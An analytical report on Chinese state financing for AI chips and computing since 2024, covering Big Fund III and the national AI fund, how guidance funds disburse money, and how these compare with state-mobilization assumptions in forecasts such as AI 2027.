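# China's state funding for AI chips and computing since 2024: Big Fund III, the national AI fund and local subsidies

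## How Chinese state money reaches chip makers and data centers

China's government supports artificial intelligence (AI) hardware with investment funds, grants, cheap loans, price discounts and purchases by state-owned companies. Some of the money goes to chip factories, and some to data centers that buy chips and run AI models on them. The two most prominent national funds since 2024 are Big Fund III and the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund (the national AI fund). Big Fund III, the third phase of the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, has a registered capital of 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion at the 2024 rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar. The national AI fund followed in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan. Big Fund III promised almost all of that money, so adding the two sums counts it twice.

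Provinces and cities run their own funds and also hand out subsidies. A fund's registered capital is the amount its owners have promised to contribute, which they may take many years to pay. It is harder to establish how much money has reached factories and data centers. This matters for forecasts in which Beijing commits the country's resources to AI.

### Who decides and who pays

The State Council, China's cabinet, must approve any national fund that draws on the central budget, according to January 2025 guidance from the General Office of the State Council (2025). The Ministry of Finance then acts as the government's investor and is responsible for the budget, the state's assets and the statistics. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the chip, electronics and telecoms industries. It founded the national AI fund jointly with the Ministry of Finance, according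 to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, guides which industries the funds enter and has tightened approval of new data centers.

Policy banks, which lend in support of government goals, are another source. The largest, the China Development Bank, also buys stakes. Its investment arm held 23 percent of the first Big Fund and the Ministry of Finance held 26 percent, according to a 2018 article quoted in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021). The state tobacco company and China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company, also held shares, and no private investor took part in that first phase. Chinese officials use the term "social capital" for all money from outside the budget, including from state companies and state banks, so a fund that "attracts social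 capital" may have attracted more state money.

The state-owned telecom companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom also build data centers and buy servers. The state sets many of their goals, but this spending appears in the companies' accounts rather than in any government budget.

Provinces and cities provide much of the money. They play a key part in handing out grants and tax breaks, but the sums are hard to track because China is unwilling to share the details, according to Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal*. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) points out that local planning and industry offices still answer mainly to their own governments. Beijing sets the priorities and local officials carry them out, often in many places at once. Xi Jinping complained about this in July 2025, asking whether every province should be developing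 AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. Local governments also need income to pay what they promise, and the land sales that financed many local funds collapsed after 2020.

### What each instrument costs

The same 100 yuan can cost the state 100 yuan, 2 yuan or nothing, depending on how it travels.

| Instrument | What the state gives | What it costs in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Equity stake | Cash, in return for shares | The loss if the shares sell for less than the state paid; a profit if they sell for more |
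| Grant | Cash | The whole sum |
| Compute voucher | Part of a firm's bill for rented computing power | The amount that firms redeem |
| Cheap loan | Cash at a below-market interest rate | The missing interest, plus any default |
| Tax break | No cash | The tax it does not collect |
| Electricity discount | A lower price per unit of power | The discount times the power used, though a grid company or other customers may carry it |
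| Purchase by a state company | Cash, in return for chips, servers or computing time | Whatever the company overpays against its best alternative |

If a state bank lends 100 yuan at 2 percent to a firm that would pay 4 percent elsewhere, the bank gives up 2 yuan a year. Counting the full 100 yuan as a subsidy greatly overstates the support. It is easy to make a similar mistake with equity funds. Wang warns against comparing the Big Fund directly with the American CHIPS and Science Act, which appropriated $52.7 billion for semiconductors. The American law is a finite package of grants and tax credits, while the Big Fund buys shares that it can later sell, and its headline total excludes other Chinese subsidies that operate alongside it.

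In practice, a fund's stake can work much like a loan. More than half of local funds have used contracts that oblige a start-up to buy back the fund's shares if it misses a target for revenue or a stock-market listing, according to the studies that DiPippo and colleagues summarize. Such contracts shift some of the risk a shareholder would normally carry from the fund to the start-up.

State support is hardest to measure when it comes through purchases. A 2025 policy from the State Council's General Office gives domestic products a 20 percent price advantage when government tenders are evaluated. When a buyer pays more for a domestic server that is as good as the foreign one, the subsidy is the difference in price. If the domestic server is worse, the buyer also loses performance, and that loss does not appear in any budget.

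Economists try to compare these instruments by estimating what each would cost as a cash payment from the budget. *Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), did so for cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land, and put the total at about 4 percent of China's GDP a year for all favored industries together. The estimate leaves out equity stakes. This omission matters for chips and AI because, as DiPippo and colleagues show, direct subsidies and tax breaks have leveled off or fallen since about 2022, while Beijing has come to act more as an investor.

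Provinces and cities offer most compute vouchers, alongside subsidies for AI models and incentives for skilled workers, according to FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025). A city spends only as much of its voucher budget as firms claim, and it gets no asset that it could later sell.

### How a state fund works

Beijing and local governments now channel much of their support through government guidance funds, which are state-sponsored investment funds meant to draw other investors into favored industries. Most Chinese private equity funds, state-sponsored or not, are limited partnerships. Their investors, called limited partners, each promise a sum, called a commitment, and can lose no more than that if the fund fails, according to the China chapter of Chambers' *Investment Funds 2026* (2026). A general partner, usually the fund's manager or one of the manager's subsidiaries, picks the investments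 and runs the fund.

The partners usually pay their commitments in instalments, which the manager requests through capital calls when it needs money. The manager makes new deals during an investment period, commonly the first several years of the fund's life. After that, it seeks to exit its investments by selling the shares on a stock exchange or to another investor, or by having the company buy them back. The proceeds go to the partners or, where the contract permits, into new deals.

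Some state-backed funds are companies rather than partnerships, and their investors are shareholders. The three Big Funds are companies, while the national AI fund is a partnership. One reason for the difference is that China's partnership law bars state-owned enterprises from serving as general partners, although in practice their subsidiaries often escape the ban. The two forms work alike for tracking money, since investors in both commit a sum first and pay it in later.

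A government usually intends to supply only a minority of a guidance fund's money. Luong and colleagues found that most funds aimed to raise 70 to 80 percent from other investors. Local terms can be more generous. Xiamen, a city in Fujian province, now lets the government supply up to 70 percent of the money in funds backed by its 5-billion-yuan science and venture fund, and lets those funds run for up to 12 years (厦门市人民政府办公厅, *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施*, 2025).

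Many funds invest through sub-funds, separate partnerships that each cover one field or region. In the three-tier national venture fund launched in 2025, the national company invests in regional funds, which invest in sub-funds typically run by private venture firms. Each tier adds a decision, a contract, a delay and the interests of the people running it. Wang found that a nominal investment horizon of 15 to 20 years at the top tier can shrink to three to five years by the time the money reaches a company, partly because local officials change posts about that often and want results to show for their time in office.

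### The rules since 2025

The January 2025 guidance covers government investment funds at every level. It divides them into industry funds, which should focus on key segments of production chains, and venture funds, which back young technology companies. Finance departments set the size and schedule of the government's contributions based on how fast the fund invests, so that money does not sit idle. Managers' fees should generally depend on paid-in capital or the amount invested, which removes the incentive to announce a large fund and leave it unfunded. Sub-funds should in principle invest directly in projects, to limit the number of layers.

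Other clauses apply to local governments, which may not borrow illegally to pay their share of a fund or force state companies or banks to contribute. They also may not set up funds to lure companies from elsewhere, and the General Office of the State Council encourages them to reduce or drop requirements that a fund invest a fixed proportion locally. County governments need approval from a higher level of government for any new fund. Officials are to judge funds over their whole life and tolerate normal losses. Governments must also keep paying what they owe to existing funds.

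A year later the NDRC and three ministries issued rules on where the money may go, the first national framework of its kind according to Zhu (2026), in *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds*. The text, 国家发展改革委's *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), keeps funds out of industries that the national catalogue marks for restriction or elimination. It prohibits five practices:

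- adding to hidden local debt through loans disguised as equity;
- trading in listed shares, apart from mergers, private placements and strategic allotments that the fund's founding plan permits;
- trading in futures and other derivatives;
- guaranteeing the debts of companies or projects;
- making investments with unlimited liability.

The ban on disguised loans concerns borrowing by local governments. The text does not mention buy-back contracts under which the start-up owes the money.

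National funds are to concentrate on a few key fields and on technologies that China lacks, while each province lists the industries its own funds may favor. Where funds in one place overlap, the rules call for adjustment and an orderly exit at the end of their term, and encourage mergers. A new fund must enter a national credit registry within 20 working days of receiving its first paid-in money. An entry is evidence that a first payment was made, but not that the owners have paid the rest. The rules last five years, and any separate instruction from the Party leadership or the State Council about a particular fund overrides them, so the national chip funds could be treated differently.

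The NDRC issued a system for scoring funds on the same day. Fit with policy makes up 60 percent of a fund's score, according to *四部门重磅发文,政府投资基金力挺新质生产力* (2026) from the news site Huanqiu (环球网). In June 2026 the State Council's General Office tightened supervision again with guidelines for private investment funds, including government and state-company funds, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost oversight of private investment funds* (2026).

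### From an announcement to a working chip

The table uses a hypothetical 100-yuan fund to show how much figures for the same money can differ. The last column gives the fund's position after one year.

| Stage | What has happened | Yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A government has named a sum | 100 |
| Registered | The owners have signed for their shares of it | 100 |
| Paid in | The owners have transferred cash to the fund | 20 |
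| Invested | The fund has bought shares in a chip company | 12 |
| Spent on equipment | The company has paid for machines | 5 |
| Running | The machines turn out working chips | 0 |
| Used | Customers run programs on those chips | 0 |

For example, a fund manager might collect 20 yuan from the fund's investors in the first year. The fund spends 1 yuan on fees and 12 on shares in a chip company, and keeps the other 7 in the bank. Of the 12 yuan, 4 go to an earlier shareholder who wants to sell, so the company receives none of that money. The fund uses the other 8 to buy new shares from the company, which spends 5 on machines and keeps 3 for wages and later bills. Its engineers install the machines in the second year and need most of the third to get enough good chips out of them.

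Every figure in the column is correct, and which one to use depends on the question. The owners have paid 20 yuan, companies and their shareholders have received 12, and 5 has been spent on new equipment. Reading the headline figure as a year's spending overstates that spending at least fivefold.

Investing through layers of funds inflates reported totals further, because some money is counted twice. Suppose the fund promises 30 of its 100 yuan to a sub-fund and a city promises another 20. The sub-fund registers 50 yuan, and a newspaper that adds up the two funds reports 150, although the owners and the city have promised only 120. Selling stakes can have the opposite effect. If the fund sells its 12-yuan stake for 18 and reinvests the proceeds, it can end up investing more over its life than its owners paid in.

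The actual totals also show gaps between targets, commitments and investments. At the end of 2024, China had 2,023 guidance funds for industry and venture capital, with a combined target of 10.39 trillion yuan and commitments of 6.44 trillion, according to a count by the research firm Zero2IPO that Wang cites. DiPippo and colleagues put commitments above 13 trillion yuan by 2025, with roughly half invested. The two counts evidently define commitments differently, and 13 trillion looks closer to a target than to signed commitments. Money paid into a fund can also go uninvested. Luong and colleagues report that China's National Audit Office checked a sample of provincial venture guidance funds in 2018 and found that one in six had never made an outside investment.

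Other forms of support skip some of these steps. A grant goes directly from a government budget to a company. For vouchers, a city announces a total amount, issues them, and pays when companies redeem them. An electricity discount starts to cost money only when the servers are running.

### Money for factories and money for computing

State funding for chip making covers production machines, materials, design work and factory buildings. It adds no computing power in the year the fund pays it out. If the factory succeeds, it produces chips for years, but someone else must buy them, put them into servers and supply the electricity.

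State money for computing pays for data centers, the servers inside them and rented time on those servers. It can add AI computing power within months, because the chips already exist. But part of any data-center budget goes into land, buildings and cooling. Vouchers help firms rent existing servers, so they raise use first and add hardware only if operators respond to the demand by buying more. When Chinese factories cannot make enough chips and American export controls limit the supply of foreign ones, extra money for computing partly bids up the price of the chips on sale.

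Big Fund III is aimed at chip-making equipment and chip design, according to DiPippo and colleagues. Wang describes the national AI fund as an investor in young companies, from suppliers of computing power and data to makers of robots and self-driving cars. By these descriptions, neither fund exists mainly to buy servers. State telecom companies, cities and private technology firms buy most AI servers, so even if all 344 billion yuan were paid out quickly, Chinese data centers would not gain computing power worth that amount the same year.

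## Scenarios: what a Chinese state mobilization for AI is assumed to look like

A mobilization scenario is a forecast or story in which a government directs national money, chips, power and laboratories toward advanced AI. Forecasters have written several about China since 2024. These scenarios assume measures quite different from Big Fund III. The most detailed one depends more on an order to pool the chips China already has than on new money.

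### China in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story of AI from mid-2025 through 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

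In the story, China is short of chips in mid-2026. It holds about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, equal to 3 million H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used in 2024 that forecasters use as a unit. That total has doubled in a year. Huawei's chips account for 800,000 of the 1.5 million units added, smuggled Nvidia chips for 450,000 and legal imports for 250,000.

In the scenario, China's leader, who had distrusted software companies and avoided a big AI push, fully commits to one and starts to nationalize AI research. The companies at first only exchange ideas, but by the end of 2026 they also share model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model, and divide tasks among their data centers. Within about a year, the best researchers have merged into a collective led by DeepCent. The government also creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant,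 with a giant data center and secure housing for the researchers. The zone receives over 80 percent of new chips from the start and over 90 percent by the end of the year.

| Date in the story | China's share of world AI compute | Part of China's compute inside the zone | Size of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 12% | Construction begins | Power for the world's largest single cluster, few chips yet |
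| February 2027 | Not stated | 40% | 2 million H100-equivalents, 2 gigawatts |
| August 2027 | 10% | 60% | 5 million H100-equivalents, 4 gigawatts |

China's share of world compute falls during the mobilization because American companies are buying even faster. The government gains by concentrating the compute it has. The collective already uses almost half of the country's AI compute in mid-2026. By August 2027 it uses "almost all" of it according to the main text, though the figures in a footnote total 75 percent, with 60 percent in the zone and 15 percent elsewhere. China also steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. Even so, DeepCent progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace that August, mainly because it has too few chips.

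*AI 2027* refers to Big Fund III briefly, in a footnote. Where the story describes the Chinese leader as unenthusiastic about software, the footnote adds that the Party had, by contrast, been working seriously on semiconductors, and links to a Reuters report on the fund's creation. The fund is therefore part of the situation before the mobilization.

Most of the numbers come from a technical supplement, Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Dean expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and China's share to stay at 12 to 13 percent, so China's own stock must grow just as fast. The share of world compute that China uses to develop AGI rises from 2 or 3 percent at the end of 2024 to 12 percent at the end of 2027. Nearly all of that increase in share comes from reassigning chips. Recommendation algorithms and other everyday services previously used most of China's AI chips,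 but by 2027 AGI development uses 90 percent of them.

Neither text gives a budget for the Chinese state, but Dean's table of worldwide spending on AI data centers allows a rough estimate. That spending rises from $600 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027. If China accounts for 12 percent of it, Chinese spending is $72 billion in 2026 and $120 billion in 2027. China's GDP was about 140 trillion yuan in 2025, or $20.6 trillion at 6.8 yuan to the dollar, so the 2027 amount is nearly 0.6 percent of GDP. These estimates cover all Chinese buyers, including private companies, and the story gives no figure for the state's share.

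### How the authors have revised it

Many readers thought the scenario underrated China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* replied that the contest depends mainly on compute. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent, and expected those shares to hold through 2027. China would pool two-thirds of its chips, or 10 percent of the world total, in one national effort that would begin in 2026 and be nearly complete by 2027. The leading American company alone would have 15 to 20 percent of the world total. *Why America Wins* also estimated that export controls had raised the cost of computing power for Chinese companies by about 60 percent, which would further increase the bill estimated above.

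The essay describes its assumptions about Chinese centralization as conservative. It aims to show that America would lead even if Beijing moved fast and Washington hardly centralized at all. If the Chinese government pools its chips late or only in part, the forecast of an American lead grows stronger. The mid-2026 decree is therefore an assumption, not a firm prediction of what Beijing would do.

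They have also changed their dates. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, and allowing for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) would come between mid-2028 and mid-2030 instead of in 2027. The personal forecasts of the scenario's writers also lengthened during 2025, and two of them shortened theirs again in early 2026, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the original timelines. An August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened them slightly further. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a recommendation rather than a forecast, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and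 Chinese governments did not act to delay it.

The February review did not grade the China storyline. In the scenario, China's leadership commits to mobilization because AI has become too capable to ignore, so slower AI progress should also delay the decision. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the 15 months from April 2025 to the decision in mid-2026 become about 23, which moves the decision to spring 2027. If Beijing did not order a mobilization in the summer of 2026, that is only weak evidence against the scenario.

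Chip factories would also matter more if rapid AI progress came later. *Why America Wins* argues that China cannot make enough of its own chips by 2027 because its leading chipmaker, SMIC, lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The group thought China might produce chips in significant numbers in the early 2030s if export controls stayed leaky, or in the late 2030s if America enforced them strictly. It conceded that China would be in a strong position if the rapid phase of AI progress came only in the 2030s. Money invested in chip-making equipment in 2024 could therefore help China a great deal if the contest lasts until 2035, though it would make almost no difference by 2027.

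China's starting share is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project now assumes 11 percent for 2026, rising to nearly 16 percent by the end of the decade, according to *Compute Forecast*, part of the European scenario project Europe 2031. That is close to an estimate of 11.5 percent, measured by electrical power, from a database of chip owners kept by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that, measured by computing power, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the share had been falling. If both figures cover the same chips, Chinese-owned chips do less than half as much computing per watt as the world average. The 12 percent in *AI 2027* refers to computing power, so the 5 percent figure is the better comparison. Epoch AI's count leaves out some chips and goes by ownership, whereas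 Dean also includes chips that Chinese users rent abroad. Even with those added, China may well have entered 2026 with a smaller share than the scenario assumed.

### Building more, or getting in by other routes

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a different account of Chinese strength in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). The chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, opens by warning that China "isn't at all out of the game yet". Aschenbrenner argues that once the Party recognizes what AGI means, it has a clear path to being competitive unless American laboratories greatly improve their security.

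He argues that China has shown it can make fairly advanced chips, and he expects it to make them in large numbers if the state pays. By the end of the decade the largest training clusters may need around 100 gigawatts, so the main difficulty would be building power plants and data centers. In about a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American projects waited for permits. China might therefore outbuild the United States. It could close any remaining gap by stealing algorithms and model weights, which is why he emphasizes security so heavily.

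*Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, also predicts a large American effort, with many trillions of dollars going into chips, data centers and power before 2030 and American electricity production growing by tens of percent.

The AI Futures Project disagrees about what will run short. It accepts that China has a big advantage in energy but argues that power is no use without chips to run on it, and that America can find enough electricity through 2028. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) also says that China leads in energy, while the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors and cloud computing. It rates the two sides as level in AI models. The falling Chinese share that Epoch AI measured suggests that chips were still the tighter limit at the end of 2025. Aschenbrenner's argument concerned much larger clusters than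 any that existed then, so it could still prove right.

Money and construction matter less in two scenarios for 2028 that Anthropic, the American AI company, published in 2026. In these scenarios, China's position depends on whether it gets American chips and whether its companies can copy American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has an interest in that framing because it competes with Chinese developers and argues for strict export controls. The mechanism still matters here because a state could help its companies obtain chips and data without any visible rise in spending.

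| Text | What the Chinese state does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* and its supplement | Pools existing chips, sends new ones to a single site and merges the laboratories | Centralized compute, control of developers |
| *Situational Awareness* | Builds power plants, chip factories and data centers on a huge scale, and steals what it lacks | Much higher spending, paid out quickly |
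| Anthropic's 2028 scenarios | Benefits from foreign chips and copied models | Imports, smuggling and distillation, with little trace in budgets |

None of these texts gives a yearly figure for Chinese state spending. The closest figure is in *China's $295 Billion AI Bet*, which summarizes press reports of a plan to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years.

### Four signs of mobilization

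Because the scenarios differ, no single number can confirm or refute them all. Four signs cover most of what they assume about the state.

| Sign | What to count | What the scenarios suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly state-directed spending as a share of GDP | Cash that budgets, state funds, policy banks and state companies spend on AI chips and computing in one year | 0.4% as a historical reference; up to 0.6% if the state paid the whole bill implied by Dean's forecast |
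| Speed of disbursement | Time from a promise to money reaching a company or project | Months, or a year or two at most |
| Share of national compute under one authority | AI chips whose use one body can decide, divided by all AI chips in the country | Almost 50% at the start, then 67% to 90% by the end of 2027 |
| State control of leading developers | Whether officials can decide what the companies train, whom they employ and what they share | Merged laboratories and shared model weights |

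The 0.4 percent comes from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, the two American programs that writers on AI most often cite. Each received about that share of American GDP in its peak year of funding, according to Deborah Stine's 2009 comparison for the Congressional Research Service. The same share of China's GDP is about 560 billion yuan a year, more than one and a half times the registered capital of Big Fund III. Because the American figures cover a single year's spending, the comparable Chinese figure is yearly disbursement.

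The spending figure has two weaknesses as a sign of mobilization. First, private companies can pass the threshold without a government order. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), America's biggest technology firms will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of American GDP. Second, Beijing could reach 0.4 percent of China's GDP for AI by redirecting a tenth of the support that Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate it already gives favored industries. High spending would show that AI had become expensive and a priority, but not that one authority was directing the effort.

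A crash program differs from ordinary industrial policy in its speed. In the scenario, the zone at Tianwan holds 2 million H100-equivalents about eight months after the leader's decision. At Dean's 2026 cost of $20,000 per unit, the equipment comes to $40 billion, or 272 billion yuan, nearly four-fifths of Big Fund III's registered capital. The state might not have to pay for all of it, because some of the chips would come from orders that companies had already placed. But a fund that calls in its capital slowly and buys minority stakes could not finance the build-up that quickly.

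Centralized compute is the sign of state mobilization closest to the core of *AI 2027*, and the scenario and related work give several figures for it. *Why America Wins* puts two-thirds of China's compute in the national effort, the scenario's August 2027 footnote puts the share at 75 percent, and Dean has 90 percent of China's compute working on AGI by the end of 2027. State control over what runs in a data center is stronger evidence of centralization than state ownership. A state telecom company may rent its servers to hundreds of customers, and a private company may have to hand over its own if the government orders it to. Chips in many small clusters are also hard to pool, because training a large model requires fast connections between thousands of chips. *AI 2027* cites geographical dispersal as one reason the collective starts with only half of the national total.

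State control of developers comes in degrees. A government can hold a small stake with a board seat, require approval for foreign investment, restrict travel by key staff, or force rivals to share their models. Only forced sharing resembles the merger in *AI 2027*. A developer's ambition to build AGI is a poor indicator of state control, since companies can have that ambition for their own reasons. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek hopes to at least double its departments to become a driving force in AGI, while its rival Zhipu plans to fund its own attempt through a domestic stock-market listing. These companies are competing with each other, and private shareholders are paying for at least part of the effort.

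### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Many analysts of Chinese policy doubt the premise behind these scenarios. They think the leadership wants AI to spread through the economy and is not racing to build AGI first. Their main evidence is the "AI Plus" policy that the State Council issued in August 2025. It calls for AI in six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. By 2027, more than 70 percent of the economy and society in those areas should be using new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), and by 2030 more than 90 percent. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". The policy doesn't make clear how officials should measure these rates, but they plainly concern adoption, and it sets no target for having the world's most capable model.

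Targets matter in the Chinese system because local officials advance their careers by meeting them. A mayor who has to raise adoption will pay for software in factories and computing time for small firms. The mayor gets no credit toward a 70 percent adoption target for giving up the city's chips to a national laboratory.

China also has an economic motive for deploying AI widely. *China's AI Takes Off* (2026), from the National University of Singapore's East Asian Institute, links the move from pilot projects to economy-wide deployment to China's structural slowdown, which Beijing hopes to manage by raising productivity. On this account, AI also serves digital government and national security, and officials increasingly treat it as general-purpose infrastructure. If AI is like electricity, a country gains most when everyone uses it, and getting the best model six months late matters little.

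Its shortage of chips gives China more reason to focus on applications, where a country with a small share of world compute has better odds than in a contest that compute decides. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes Chinese strategy similarly in his Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The plan, which some observers call "fast follow", is to spend about ten years catching up in chip production, accept a lag in computing power and models until then, and lead in applying AI. Under this plan, Big Fund III is a long-term investment in chip production, the area where China is furthest behind, and there is no reason to rush to spend the money within a year.

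Chinese commentary offers some support. Tan Zhu (2026), after talking with people in ministries, research institutes and internet companies, summed up the logic of China's AI development as benefiting others in order to strengthen oneself. Insiders wish to present the policy this way, so the summary deserves some discount. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines coverage by Chinese outlets and websites in the first days after the scenario appeared. It suggests that the lack of censorship may mean the authorities did not yet regard AGI as a security priority. But it also finds that many reports left out DeepCent and the race with America, or toned down the passages on Chinese espionage. This makes the inference shaky, because some editors evidently thought the subject was sensitive.

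Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, rejects the view that China's AI strategy centers on diffusion. He calls AGI a top-priority project within the Party's increasingly centralized planning of technology. He traces it to a 2018 Politburo session at which Xi Jinping treated frontier breakthroughs as a means to national power. He also points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with backing from the city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong* AI, although the Chinese word can mean either "general-purpose" or "general" as in AGI.

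This evidence shows that parts of the state have paid for AGI research for years, but it is much less informative about the scale of that support. A research institute costs far less than a data center with millions of chips, and a government can fund an institute as a hedge while putting most of its money elsewhere.

Beijing may also be pursuing AGI by a route that chip counts don't measure. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a project in the city of Wuhan that supplements large models with agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone are partners in the project, which its planners intend to roll out nationwide. If this approach worked, an embodied form of AGI could develop from AI used in factories and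 city services, and it would be harder to distinguish spreading AI from racing toward AGI. So far, the project is better evidence of intent than of a working alternative to large-scale computing.

The "AI Plus" policy also has evidence for both sides. Besides setting adoption targets, it calls for advances in AI chips and faster construction of ultra-large computing clusters. Hospitals, factories and teams training frontier models can all use such clusters. A government that spends to promote adoption therefore keeps the option of racing later, if the chips are in large, well-connected sites.

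Timing weakens the diffusion argument as a rebuttal of *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the leader avoids a big AI push until mid-2026, so a policy from August 2025 that favors adoption is what one would expect. Only evidence from after the scenario's mid-2026 shift can distinguish the two accounts. Total spending cannot, because a determined drive for adoption could also cost 0.4 percent of GDP. Under the diffusion reading, the money and chips go to many cities, companies and uses, and the developers remain rivals. The race that *AI 2027* describes would take chips away from those users, and companies such as Alibaba and Tencent would notice the loss immediately.

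## Founding records: what the two national funds were promised

Company registrations and stock-exchange filings show how much money Chinese institutions have agreed to contribute. Big Fund III entered the company register on 24 May 2024 with 344 billion yuan of registered capital and 19 shareholders, according to TechNode (2024). That is about as much as the first two phases raised together. Three days later, the six largest state-owned banks disclosed how much they would contribute and how long they had to pay. Less is public about the founding of the national AI fund, and much of what is known comes from officials' remarks in April 2025.

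### Who owns Big Fund III

| Shareholder | Stake | Promised, in billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Finance | 17.44% | 60 |
| China Development Bank Capital | 10.47% | 36 |
| Shanghai Guosheng Group | 6.25% to 10.47% | 21.5 to 36 |
| Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) | 6.25% | 21.5 |
| Bank of China | 6.25% | 21.5 |
| China Construction Bank | 6.25% | 21.5 |
| Agricultural Bank of China | 6.25% | 21.5 |
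| Bank of Communications | 5.81% | 20 |
| Postal Savings Bank of China | 2.33% | 8 |
| Ten others | 28% to 33% | 98 to 112.5 |

The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, lists each bank's contribution. The sums for the Ministry of Finance and for China Development Bank Capital, the policy bank's investment arm, are calculated from their stakes. The table gives a range for Guosheng, an investment company owned by the Shanghai government, because it is the third-largest shareholder and the four biggest banks share fourth place. The other ten shareholders include investment firms of the Beijing and Shenzhen governments.

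All 19 are state institutions, according to *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* (Zhang, 2025). Only the ministry's 60 billion yuan, about a sixth of the total, comes directly from the central government's finances. The ministry's roughly 36 billion yuan in the first Big Fund made up about 36 percent of that phase's registered capital and 26 percent of all the money it raised. The ministry has promised more yuan this time, but its share of registered capital has fallen by about half.

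The six banks make up much of the difference. Together they promised 114 billion yuan for 33.14 percent of the fund, as MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024) noted. No commercial bank had invested in the first two phases, according to 鄒's *商業銀行首度亮相!六大行出資1140億元入股大基金三期*. People in the industry interviewed for that article attributed the change to new capital rules. Since January 2024, shares that a bank holds for policy reasons with the State Council's special approval have carried a risk weight of 250 percent, down from 400. A risk weight determines how much capital a bank must hold against possible losses on an asset. With a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent, a bank now needs 20 yuan of capital for every 100 yuan of such shares, down from 32. If the whole 114 billion qualifies, the six banks need almost 14 billion yuan less capital than under the old rules.

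The rule made the investment cheaper for the banks, but ICBC's *Announcement on External Investment* describes the purchase to shareholders as a strategic decision to serve the real economy and as part of a big bank's responsibilities. It contains no forecast of returns. Bank of China's announcement of the same name gives nearly the same reasons in nearly the same words, which suggests that the banks were carrying out a common instruction. Both banks are using their own capital, so the money will not appear as spending in any government budget.

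### Ten years to pay

ICBC and Bank of China must each pay their 21.5 billion yuan in full by May 2034, ten years after the fund's registration. 鄒 reports the same deadline for the other four banks. The remaining 13 founders probably also have ten years, since all 19 signed the same agreement, but the bank filings describe only the banks' own obligations. Neither ICBC nor Bank of China mentions yearly instalments, so on these terms a bank could pay everything in the first year or most of it in the last.

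ICBC and Bank of China both warned that their ten-year payment period also needed approval from the relevant authorities under China's revised Company Law, which took effect on 1 July 2024 and tightened the deadlines for paying in capital. Without that approval, the owners would presumably have to pay sooner.

Spread evenly over ten years, 344 billion yuan comes to 34.4 billion a year, or $4.8 billion at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. Matching the peak of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program as a share of GDP would take 560 billion yuan a year, and 34.4 billion is about 6 percent of that. At that pace, the owners would have paid in about 87 billion yuan by early December 2026. Actual payments may differ from these averages because capital calls depend on the timing of deals.

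The boards of Bank of China and ICBC approved their investment in Big Fund III on 28 and 30 November 2023. They kept it confidential for six months because nobody had yet signed the founding agreement. After registration, the fund took another seven months to begin operating, on 31 December 2024, according to Shilov's *China starts Big Fund III spending*. It therefore took 13 months to get from the banks' approval to the start of operations, whereas in *AI 2027* the Chinese government needs only about eight months to fill a site with 2 million H100-equivalents.

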